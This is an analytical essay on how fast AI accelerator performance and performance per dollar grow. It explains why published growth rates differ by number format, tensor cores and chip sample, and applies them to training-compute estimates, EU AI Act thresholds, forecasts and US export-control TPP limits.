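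Benchmarks are also too recent to show trends that start in 2007. MLPerf's first results date from 2018, and the oldest chip on InferenceX's list is the A100, from 2020. An index calculated from specifications could go back further, but a single GPU from 2007 has too little memory to hold a modern language model, so its score would be close to zero.

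## Fitting a growth rate and explaining why published rates differ

Benchmarks don't go back far enough to show a long trend, so researchers fit growth rates to peak figures. Their estimates for the speed of a single chip range from 23% to 138% a year. At the lowest rate, speed doubles in a little over three years, and at the highest, in under ten months. Most of the difference comes from which circuits and number formats the researchers counted, and a smaller part from which chips they included.

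### The log-linear fit

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Researchers therefore take the logarithm of each chip's performance and fit a line to it:

ln(performance) = a + b × year

The slope b gives both of the usual measures:

- annual growth = e^b − 1
- doubling time = ln 2 ÷ b

Five NVIDIA data-center GPUs are enough for an example:

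| GPU | Year | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 3.05 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 4.83 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 5.74 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 6.90 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 7.72 |

To find the slope, we multiply each year's distance from the average year by the matching logarithm's distance from the average logarithm, and add up the products. We then divide by the sum of the years' squared distances from their average. This gives 23.6 ÷ 44.8 = 0.527, which means growth of 69% a year and a doubling time of 1.3 years.

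With so few chips, the growth rate depends heavily on which ones are included. Comparing only the first and last chips gives 79% a year. Leaving out the P100, the only chip without tensor cores, gives 53%.

Researchers usually publish a confidence interval with the rate. The interval reflects how closely the chips follow the fitted line, but not whether the researchers chose the right number format or circuit. Two studies can therefore both be correct even if their intervals are narrow and don't overlap.

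Price studies often report how fast the price of an operation falls, which differs from the growth in performance per dollar. If the price falls by 40%, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as many operations, a gain of 67%.

### AI Impacts' three rates

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), whose primary author was Asya Bergal, was an early estimate that separated tensor cores from other circuits. Bergal estimated that the price of GPU performance fell tenfold every 17 years in FP32, every 10 years in FP16, and every 5 years in FP16 with tensor cores included. These rates are equivalent to 15%, 26% and 58% more performance per dollar each year, respectively.

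The data consisted of 38,138 retail prices for 352 GPUs. Bergal dropped the cheapest 5% in each period to exclude brief bargains, then fitted a line through the lowest remaining prices. The FP32 series covers 2011 to 2020, and both FP16 series start in 2015. Launch prices gave faster declines, falling tenfold every 12.5, 8 and 4 years for the three series.

AI Impacts' fastest series, "half-precision fused multiply-add", differs from ordinary FP16 figures because it includes tensor cores. Ordinary FP16 figures also count fused multiply-adds, although the series name suggests otherwise. In a footnote, AI Impacts calculates the FP64 peak of NVIDIA's K40 as 15 multiprocessors × 64 units × 2 operations × 745 MHz = 1.43 trillion FLOP/s, where the factor of 2 is for the fused multiply-add.

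### The FP32 studies

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI analyzed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that FP32 performance per dollar grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs common in machine learning research, and 2.95 years for the 57 GPUs that offered the most performance per dollar in a given month.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also had FP16 figures for 91 GPUs, which gave a doubling time of about 2.3 years. This was not significantly different from the FP32 doubling time, so they used FP32 for the rest of the study. But the 95% confidence interval for FP16 ran from 1.69 to 3.62 years, or from 51% to 21% growth a year, so the data were too sparse to show whether the format mattered.

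They doubted AI Impacts' faster rate for tensor cores because it rested on nine data points. They also restated AI Impacts' three rates as a tenfold fall every 14.7, 10 and 6.1 years, but AI Impacts published 17, 10 and 5, so it is safer to take the rates from the original.

One of the two authors later wrote that FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it ignores tensor cores and shorter number formats, and that both authors had known this at the time. The author added that effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

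Epoch AI's 2023 study included tensor cores but fitted its main trend to FP32. Among 45 AI chips, FP32 performance doubled every 2.3 years. Only eight chips had a tensor FP16 figure, too few for a trend, so the study reported an average speedup of about 8 times over FP32. It also showed that the best chip by FP32 can be a poor choice for lower-precision work. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best FP32 performance per dollar, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as much per dollar in 4-bit integers.

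### Published rates per chip

The first table covers growth in the peak speed of one chip. Where a study gives only a growth rate or only a doubling time, the other follows from the formulas above.

| Source | Chips | Unit | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs of all classes | FP32, general-purpose cores | 23% | 3.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 35% | 2.3 |
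| Epoch AI, 2023 | 45 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 | 35% | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, current | AI chips, 2016–2025 | FP16 | 36% | 2.3 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | best 32-bit rate | 51% | 1.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same 102 GPUs | best 16-bit rate | 62% | 1.4 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | top GPU of each year, 18 in total | best 16-bit rate | 69% | 1.3 |
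| Huang's law, 2024 version | 5 NVIDIA generations, 2016–2024 | lowest format, sparse | 138% | 0.8 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute their low growth rate to the database they used, which covers laptop and desktop GPUs as well as data-center ones and mainly lists the speed of general-purpose cores.

### Published rates per dollar

Growth per dollar is usually slower than growth per chip, because chips have become more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that launch prices of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs rose 14.8% a year. With speed growing 62% a year, performance per dollar grew 41% a year (1.62 ÷ 1.148 ≈ 1.41).

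| Source | Chips | Unit | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | retail GPUs, 2011–2020 | FP32 | 15% | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts | retail GPUs, 2015–2020 | FP16 | 26% | 3.0 |
| AI Impacts | retail GPUs, 2015–2020 | FP16, tensor cores included | 58% | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips | FP32 | 39% | 2.1 |
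| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 NVIDIA data-center GPUs | best 32-bit rate | 31% | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same 68 GPUs | best 16-bit rate | 41% | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, by spending | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% | 1.7 |

The prices behind these rates are much less certain than the speeds. NVIDIA doesn't normally publish prices for its top data-center GPUs, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis. Definitions of price also vary. Epoch AI has separately estimated that the cost-effectiveness of leading chips grows about 30% a year, using a price that includes each GPU's share of the cost of an eight-GPU server.

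Baily and colleagues report that the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about 24% a year, which would mean that performance per dollar rose by 32%. But they also report that speed grew by 23% and price fell by 1%, which would raise performance per dollar by only 24%. Treating the 24% as a fall in price therefore probably overstates their result.

#### Weighting chips by spending

Most studies count every chip model equally, however few units were sold. The 49% in the table differs from the other rates because Epoch AI divides the total TPP (peak rate times number of bits) of all chips sold in a quarter by the total amount buyers spent on them. This ratio rises when buyers switch to better chips, even if no new chip comes out.

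Performance per dollar rose 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. With only 12 quarters of data, the 90% interval for the fitted growth rate runs from 36% to 66% a year. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. This is lower than the fitted rate because the first quarter lies above the fitted line. Almost a third of that quarter's spending went to chips other than NVIDIA's main products, and those chips gave more performance per dollar.

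The price data also favor chips that companies design for themselves, because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, but NVIDIA's at what customers pay. Adjusting for inflation also raises the rate, from 45% in current dollars, which Del Sozzo and colleagues use, to 49% in constant dollars.

A comparison over a longer period gives a similar rate. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much TPP per dollar as the P100 of 2016, or 49% growth a year over nine years. But this comparison uses only two chips and includes the introduction of tensor cores.

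### Pooled or separate series

The main disagreement today is over the growth rate for 16-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI puts at 36% a year and Del Sozzo and colleagues put at 62%. Epoch AI keeps general-purpose and tensor FP16 in separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them, using the tensor figure for any GPU that has tensor cores.

They argue for pooling because the two kinds of core share limited space on the chip. A designer can remove one kind to make room for more of the other, so a series for either kind alone can miss or exaggerate progress. They also object to Epoch AI's sample because it gives rarely used chips as much weight as the NVIDIA GPUs that most AI developers use.

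Separate series have the advantage that each one measures the same thing throughout. Moving work from general-purpose cores to tensor cores makes a chip much faster, but developers can make that move only once. A pooled fit treats this gain as if it happened gradually over the whole period.

#### How much each choice contributes

Del Sozzo and colleagues don't say how much of the gap comes from pooling and how much from the sample, but Epoch AI's published chip data allow a rough estimate of each. The first three rows below are new fits to those data, using rounded peak values and each chip's release year.

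| Chips | Rate used for each chip | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 84 chips in Epoch AI's FP16 series, 2016–2025 | FP16 as listed | 36% |
| 107 chips with any 16-bit figure, 2016–2025 | tensor rate where listed, otherwise FP16 | 42% |
| 136 chips, 2008–2025 | the same, with FP32 for chips that have no 16-bit figure | 55% |
| 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues' pooled rate | 62% |

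The first fit matches Epoch AI's published rate. Using tensor rates adds 6 percentage points, and including chips with only an FP32 figure adds another 13. Pooling as Del Sozzo and colleagues do therefore accounts for about 19 of the 26 points, and the choice of chips accounts for about 7.

The older chips matter so much because the FP16 series begins just before tensor cores arrived. Only six of its chips date from 2016, so the jump in performance from tensor cores barely affects a fit to that series. Adding earlier chips puts the jump near the middle of the period, where it makes the fitted line much steeper.

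The split is similar for FP32. For 11 leading NVIDIA data-center GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300, the fitted growth rate is 62% a year if TF32 on tensor cores counts as a 32-bit rate and 35% if only general-purpose cores count. Del Sozzo and colleagues quote Epoch AI's FP32 rate as 28%. Counting tensor cores therefore adds 27 percentage points for the same chips, and the choice of chips again accounts for about 7.

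Epoch AI's FP16 and tensor series overlap, however. Eight of the 84 chips in the FP16 series, including the B200 and AMD's MI300X, have the same value in the tensor series. Without those eight, the FP16 growth rate falls from 36% to about 27%. The published 36% is therefore too high for general-purpose cores, and the table understates how much tensor cores contribute.

Neither sample reflects what buyers use. Del Sozzo and colleagues' list has six versions of the K40, each weighted the same as the H100. Still, a pooled rate better describes past progress for AI developers, who moved their work to tensor cores. But because it includes gains that can't happen again, it is less useful for predicting future progress.

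### Taking Huang's law apart

Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, has had several versions. The original version, quoted by Epoch AI, was a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90% a year. *There's a new law going on* quotes a later figure from NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, of a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, or 116% a year. The version presented in 2024 compares 19 trillion FLOP/s on the P100 in 2016 with 20,000 trillion on Blackwell in 2024, about a 1,050-fold gain, or 138% a year.

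The 2024 version compares dense FP16 with sparse FP4. The next table removes one source of the gain at a time.

| Source of the gain removed | Factor | Remaining gain | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,050 | 138% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 526 | 119% |
| Shorter numbers, FP16 to FP4 | 4 | 132 | 84% |
| First tensor cores | 4 | 33 | 55% |
| Second die | 2 | 16 | 42% |

After the first two corrections, the calculation compares dense FP16 on both chips, and the growth rate falls from 138% to 84%. The factor for tensor cores is four, because the V100's tensor cores run FP16 four times as fast as its general-purpose cores. This factor covers only the first generation of tensor cores. The ratio rose to 7.4 on the H100, and that further gain is included in the remaining 42%.

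Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, gives NVIDIA's own breakdown of a 1,000-fold gain over ten years:

- shorter and simpler number formats: 16 times
- complex instructions, including those for tensor cores: 12.5 times
- better manufacturing processes: 2.5 times
- sparsity: 2 times

The comparison starts with FP32 on the K20X, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with sparse 8-bit operations on the H100, at 4,000 trillion. The numbers shrank from 32 bits to 8, a factor of four, but Dally attributes a factor of 16 in the speedup to the change in formats. One likely reason is that multipliers shrink faster than the numbers they multiply. Dally lists a 32-bit integer multiplier at 12 times the area of an 8-bit one.

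A developer who stays with FP16 on a B200 loses a factor of 4 in speed. Shorter formats may have contributed more than a factor of 4 to the hardware's gains, however. By Dally's figures, better manufacturing alone contributed only about 10% a year.

### One-time steps and lasting growth

A single jump in performance can raise a fitted growth rate for many years. If chips are spread evenly over a period of T years, and performance jumps by a factor S after a fraction p of that period, the jump adds this much to the slope b:

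6 × p × (1 − p) × ln S ÷ T

The effect is largest when the jump comes in the middle and disappears when it comes at either end.

Sparsity provides a check on the formula. NVIDIA's GPUs have had a sparse peak twice their dense peak since 2020, 13 years into the 18-year period that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied. The formula predicts that counting the sparse peak would raise their 16-bit growth rate from 62% to 70%, and they found that it rose to 73%.

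Their 62% rate, which leaves out sparsity, has a slope of 0.484. Three other jumps contributed to it:

| Jump | Year | Factor | Added to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| From FP32 to FP16 on general-purpose cores | 2016 | 2 | 0.058 |
| First tensor cores | 2017 | 4 | 0.114 |
| Second die | 2024 | 2 | 0.012 |

Removing all three leaves a slope of 0.300, or 35% a year. This estimate is rough, because the GPUs aren't evenly spread and not every new model had every improvement. But comparing leading chips directly gives almost the same rate per die. From the V100 to the B300, the 16-bit tensor peak rose 18-fold in eight years, or ninefold per die, which is 32% a year.

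#### The catching-up effect

AI Impacts suggested in 2020 that the rapid fall in FP16 prices might be a "catching up" effect, as designers gave more of each chip to FP16, rather than a sign of more fundamental progress. This kind of reallocation has to slow down once there is little chip space left to reassign.

AI Impacts' figures support this explanation. At a tenfold gain every 10 years, FP16 performance per dollar would rise 3.2-fold in five years. With tensor cores, it rose tenfold over the same period, which is 3.2 times as much. AI Impacts separately estimated that some GPUs with tensor cores were about half an order of magnitude better than earlier ones, or about 3.2 times. A single jump of that size is therefore enough to explain the whole difference between the two rates.

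Epoch AI estimates that new formats and tensor cores account for about half of the overall improvement since their introduction. The share is higher for NVIDIA's leading chips. From FP32 on the P100 to 16-bit tensor operations on the B200, peak performance rose 212-fold, while the FP32 peak of the general-purpose cores rose only sevenfold. The remaining factor of 30, from new formats and tensor cores, is almost two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

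Dally's energy figures suggest why tensor cores can't repeat their first jump. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. A general-purpose FP16 multiply-accumulate uses only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so 95% of the energy is overhead. A tensor-core instruction does 110 picojoules of arithmetic, which cuts the overhead to 21%. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save only about a fifth of the energy.

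#### Whether new steps will keep coming

One objection to removing these jumps is that they have arrived regularly. NVIDIA added FP16 in 2016, tensor cores in 2017, sparsity in 2020, FP8 in 2022, and both FP4 and a second die in 2024. If such improvements keep coming, the higher growth rate could continue even though no single improvement sustains it.

However, several of these sources of growth are running out. Number formats can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1. More dies can go into a package, but each one adds cost and power use without improving the silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue at the same rates, because many of the gains came from short-term solutions such as shorter formats and multiple dies.

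As an early test of these rates, Rubin's dense 16-bit peak is 1.8 times that of the B200 from two years earlier, or growth of 33% a year. That is close to the rate without the jumps and well below 62% a year, which would have produced a 2.6-fold increase. Over the same two years, the FP8 peak almost quadrupled, growing 97% a year. NVIDIA can still produce large jumps in the formats it favors, but 16-bit performance no longer rises with them.

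## Using the result in compute estimates, forecasts and export rules

Switching number formats can double an estimate of training compute, and a ten-year projection can change almost sixfold depending on which of the disputed growth rates is used.

### Counting from the model or from the hardware

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) describes two ways to estimate the computation in a training run. One is to count the operations from the model's design, which for most language models means using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. For the European Commission's (2025) example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula doesn't depend on the number format, because a matrix product takes the same number of operations in FP4 as in FP32.

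The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

An estimate of training compute based on hardware depends on the number format, because each format has its own peak speed. Analysts need this kind of estimate when a developer hasn't published the size of the model or of its training data.

Missing details can make the hardware method very inaccurate. For its 2022 dataset of more than 120 models, Epoch AI often assumed 10% utilization and had to guess the GPU from the year of publication. If a run on V100s reached 40% of the tensor peak, assuming 10% would make the estimate too low by a factor of 4. Mistakenly using the FP32 peak as well would lower it by another factor of 8, for a combined error of a factor of 32.

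### A run on either side of a legal threshold

Suppose a company trains a model on 3,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 40% of peak. The estimate depends on which dense peak the analyst uses:

- 16-bit peak: 3,000 × 7.78 × 10⁶ × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 8-bit peak: 3,000 × 7.78 × 10⁶ × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act has a threshold between these two results. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Such models count as posing systemic risk, and their developers have extra obligations.

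The two estimates correspond to different training runs. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for 15 trillion tokens and 1.8 × 10²⁵ is enough for 31 trillion. An analyst who knows the parameter and token counts can therefore tell which estimate is right without knowing the format. Otherwise, they should report both.

The 8-bit estimate is probably too high, because FP8 runs tend to reach a smaller share of their peak. If FP8 makes training 1.5 times as fast, as in the *LLMQ* tests, instead of twice as fast, a run that would reach 40% of peak in BF16 reaches only 30% in FP8. The estimate then falls to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still above the threshold.

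Utilization also has to be a percentage of the same peak it is multiplied by. Hu's fastest FP4 run reached 88% of the BF16 peak, which is the same speed as 22% of the FP4 peak. Multiplying 88% by the FP4 peak would make the estimate four times too high, and the reverse mistake would make it four times too low.

### What the AI Act counts

Article 51 doesn't specify a number format for its threshold, but the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines require developers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. An FP8 run therefore reaches the threshold after the same number of operations as a BF16 run, but in less time on the same chips.

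Equal counting is practical because it gives the same total as the 6 × parameters × tokens formula and doesn't require regulators to choose an exchange rate between formats. However, it slightly overstates what low-precision training achieves. At an exchange rate of 0.7, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in NVFP4 produces about as good a model as 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16, but only the first would exceed the threshold. This error seems tolerable in a rule meant to pick out models for closer attention, and the Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes.

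Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Using the peak for the wrong format changes the result by a factor of two, which alone exceeds that limit. Even an acceptable estimate can leave it unclear whether a run near the threshold crosses it. If the developer of the 16-bit run above reported 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true value could be as high as 1.2 × 10²⁵.

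#### What to include

The guidelines exclude recomputation, so the utilization in the hardware formula should be MFU.

Developers have to include the computation used to generate private training data, even for samples they throw away. Generating text takes only 2 operations per parameter per token, because there are no gradients to calculate. If the company in the example also used its 100-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens, that would add 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP. The total for the 16-bit run would rise to 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cross the threshold. Generation usually uses a much smaller share of a chip's peak throughput than training does, and often a shorter number format, so an estimate based on hardware use needs a separate calculation for it.

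Mixed hardware can also cause errors. For runs that use several kinds of chip, the European Commission recommends averaging their peaks, weighted by the number of chips of each kind. This works if all the chips reach the same utilization. Suppose 1,000 H100s run at 40% of their 16-bit peak and 1,000 B300s run at 21% of theirs. Calculating each group separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 868 quadrillion FLOP/s. Multiplying the average peak by the average utilization and the number of chips gives 988 quadrillion, which is 14% too high, almost half of the allowed error.

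### Projecting ten years ahead

Small differences in growth rate compound into large differences in performance. At Epoch AI's 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, a chip's peak would grow about 22-fold in ten years. At the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, it would grow about 124-fold. The second projection is 1.4 times the first after two years, 2.4 times after five and 5.7 times after ten. Growth of 62% a year would reach the 22-fold gain in 6.4 years instead of 10.

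Much of the 62% comes from steps that designers can take only once. The next table removes them one at a time, using their estimated contributions to the fitted slope.

| What continues | Growth a year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| everything in the 62% trend | 62% | 124 |
| all but the move from FP32 to FP16 | 53% | 71 |
| also without the first tensor cores | 37% | 23 |
| also without the second die | 35% | 20 |

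These figures are for 16-bit arithmetic. A forecast of training speed also has to allow for moves to shorter formats and assume when those gains will end. Suppose a lab trains in FP8 today, 16-bit peaks grow 35% a year, and the lab moves to FP4 but never to anything shorter. On a B300, after correcting for accuracy, FP4 is worth about 2.4 times the BF16 rate and FP8 about 1.8 times, so the move multiplies training speed by about 1.33. Ten years of 16-bit growth multiplies it by about 20, for a total gain of 20 × 1.33 ≈ 27.

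In a very optimistic case, the lab moves from 8 bits to 4, then to 2, then to 1, and each step doubles the speed without reducing quality. This multiplies the gain by 8, for a total of about 160. The lab couldn't repeat these gains from lower precision in the following decade.

Extending a trend that mixes number formats gives much higher forecasts. The 2024 version of Huang's law, at 138% a year, implies a gain of about 5,800-fold in ten years, which is 290 times the gain from 35% growth. Halving the width of the number format three more times and getting another doubling from sparsity would supply a factor of 16 at most, so the remaining factor of 18 would have to come from new inventions or more silicon per GPU. Nothing in the record rules that out, but the trend alone is no reason to expect it.

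A 20- to 30-fold increase over ten years therefore seems a reasonable central estimate for the training speed of one GPU, with a 124-fold increase as a high case. The high case requires new gains in speed as large as the one from the first tensor cores.

### What a current forecast assumes

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses such a rate to forecast total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents calculated from peak specifications. It assumes that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Spending by the largest cloud companies was growing about 70% a year, so the computing power they buy would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 3, partly because the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025.

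The table shows how the forecast changes with other published rates for performance per dollar, assuming that spending keeps growing 70% a year.

| Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought each year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Epoch AI, leading chips) | 2.2-fold | 53 |
| 41% (Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit) | 2.4-fold | 79 |
| 49% (Epoch AI, TPP weighted by spending) | 2.5-fold | 104 |

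The choice of rate changes a five-year forecast by a factor of two. The assumed growth in spending matters more. If spending grew 20% a year instead of 70%, the figure in the first row would fall from 53 to 9.

A common error is to multiply growth in spending by growth in performance per chip. Chips have become more expensive, so a buyer who spends 70% more each year doesn't get 70% more chips. Using the per-chip rate of 62% a year gives a 158-fold gain in five years, twice the result from the same researchers' per-dollar rate of 41%. Growth in spending should be multiplied by growth in performance per dollar, growth in the number of chips by growth in performance per chip, and growth in electric power by growth in performance per watt.

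Epoch AI uses power to estimate the computing capacity available to OpenAI:

| End of year | Data center power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 670,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | 890,000 |

Power grew about threefold each year and computing capacity about fourfold. The difference is a gain in efficiency of roughly a third a year.

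These figures leave out the extra speed of FP4. Blackwell chips supplied most of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025. Treating each FP4 operation as one 8-bit operation would double the counted capacity of a B200 and triple that of a B300. If Blackwell's share was 60%, up from zero a year earlier, the same chips would then give OpenAI growth of between 6.8-fold and 9.4-fold in 2025, instead of 4.3-fold.

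Some conclusions hold whichever growth rate for performance per dollar the analyst uses. Epoch AI argues that the leading labs can't quadruple their computing power every year for long, because once they use most of the world's supply, total spending on AI hardware would have to more than double annually. Spending would have to grow by a factor of 3.1 a year (4 ÷ 1.3) if performance per dollar grows 30% a year, and by a factor of 2.7 if it grows 49%. Epoch AI puts the starting level at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

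### The US thresholds in force

US export rules classify chips mainly by TPP, the dense peak multiplied by the number of bits, in whichever format gives the highest result. The first rule, from October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100. Under a 2023 revision, slower links no longer exempted a chip.

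Del Sozzo and colleagues list the limits for category 3A090.a, the stricter of two groups of controlled chips. A chip falls into this category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. The density threshold covers small, powerful chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

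The less strict category, 3A090.b, covers chips with either of these combinations:

- TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92
- TPP of at least 1,600, and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92

NVIDIA designed the H20 for export within these limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under 2,400. Its die must also be at least 740 square millimeters to keep its density below 3.2. A chip with the same TPP on a more advanced die below that size would need a license.

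Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute these limits to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US never enforced and has since rescinded. The limits didn't lapse with the rule. In December 2025, seven months after the government announced the rule's withdrawal, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put the H200's TPP at almost 10 times the current threshold, which matches 15,832 ÷ 1,600 = 9.9.

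#### The January 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes these rules. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau decides case by case on applications to export a chip to China or Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously, it presumed it would refuse them. The exporter still needs a license and has to meet several conditions. For example, shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to US customers.

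The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI300X comes much closer to the TPP limit, at 20,912 (1,307 × 16). The B200 exceeds both limits.

For other chips, the number format can decide whether they exceed the limit. A chip made from a single B300 die would have a TPP of 27,000 based on its FP4 peak, which is over the limit, but only 18,000 based on its FP8 peak, which is under it. Its memory bandwidth would be about 4,000 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA could bring such a chip under the limit by disabling a quarter of its FP4 capacity, which would not affect a lab that trains in FP8 or BF16.

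An independent US laboratory has to confirm each product's specifications before export. TPP is a theoretical peak, so the laboratory can't determine it just by timing a matrix multiplication. The MI300X reached only 47% of its BF16 peak in independent tests, so timing it would give a TPP of about 9,900 instead of 20,912.

#### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, extends the controls to data centers outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license for controlled chips if it knows that a data center will provide a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000 to companies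 headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that work together as one system count as one data center.

The threshold corresponds to very different amounts of computing power, depending on the chip:

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Combined 8-bit peak (quadrillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1,500 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 1,500 |
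| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 1,000 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 1,500 |

A data center with B300s reaches the threshold with a third less 8-bit capacity than one with B200s, although the two chips are equally fast in FP8 and BF16. Rubin's figure is 1,500 again because its FP8 peak is half its FP4 peak, the ratio at which both formats give the same TPP.

The US threshold limits the rate of computation, whereas the European one limits the total. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. A company that stayed within the US limit could therefore come close to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by training for a year, and exceed it by using FP8.

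### The gap between the B300 and exportable chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues use TPP to measure how far the controls hold other countries back. They calculate that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, which had been the best chip available for export. After the US agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, the ratio between the B300 and the best exportable chip fell to 3.54.

Both gaps include the B300's FP4 circuits, which neither of the other chips has. In FP8, the B300's dense peak is 4,500 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 instead of the 56,000 that Del Sozzo and colleagues use. The gaps become:

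- H20: 36,000 ÷ 2,370 = 15
- H200: 36,000 ÷ 15,832 = 2.3

The table compares these with two other ways of counting. Its second row applies the exchange rates for training, so the B300 counts as 5,400 trillion 16-bit operations per second with FP4, the H200 as 1,780 trillion with FP8, and the H20 as 270 trillion.

| What counts | B300 ÷ H20 | B300 ÷ H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak | 15 | 2.3 |
| Training, corrected for accuracy | 20 | 3.0 |
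| TPP | 23.6 | 3.54 |
| Shortest format on each chip, all operations equal | 47 | 7.1 |

TPP overstates the gap by less than a fifth for a lab that trains in FP4, but by more than half for one that stays with FP8 or BF16.

The two chips compare differently on other kinds of work. Generating text for one user depends on memory bandwidth, and the B300 has only 1.7 times as much as the H200. The H200 is much better for scientific simulation, because it can do about 50 times as many FP64 operations per second as the B300. The US has therefore approved exports of the better chip for simulation while holding back the B300.

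A country that can buy unlimited chips can make up for slower ones by buying more, so the gap in performance per dollar also matters. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300 offers 2.57 times the H200's TPP per dollar, but only 1.65 times its peak FP8 performance per dollar. The Institute for Progress puts the H200 at 70% of the B300's FP8 performance per dollar, a ratio of about 1.4. The two FP8 estimates are reasonably close given how uncertain the prices are.

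### A US advantage of 21 or 49 times

The Institute for Progress also estimated how much total AI computing power the US and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, it estimated that the US would gain 21 times as much as China if Blackwell chips are counted at their FP8 speed, and 49 times as much at their FP4 speed. It treats one FP4 operation as equal to one FP8 operation, so a B300 counts three times as much at its FP4 speed.

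The US advantage grows by a factor of 49 ÷ 21 = 2.3 rather than 3, presumably because part of the US total comes from chips that gain nothing from FP4. If a share s of the US total triples and China's total doesn't change, then 1 + 2s = 2.3, so s is about two-thirds.

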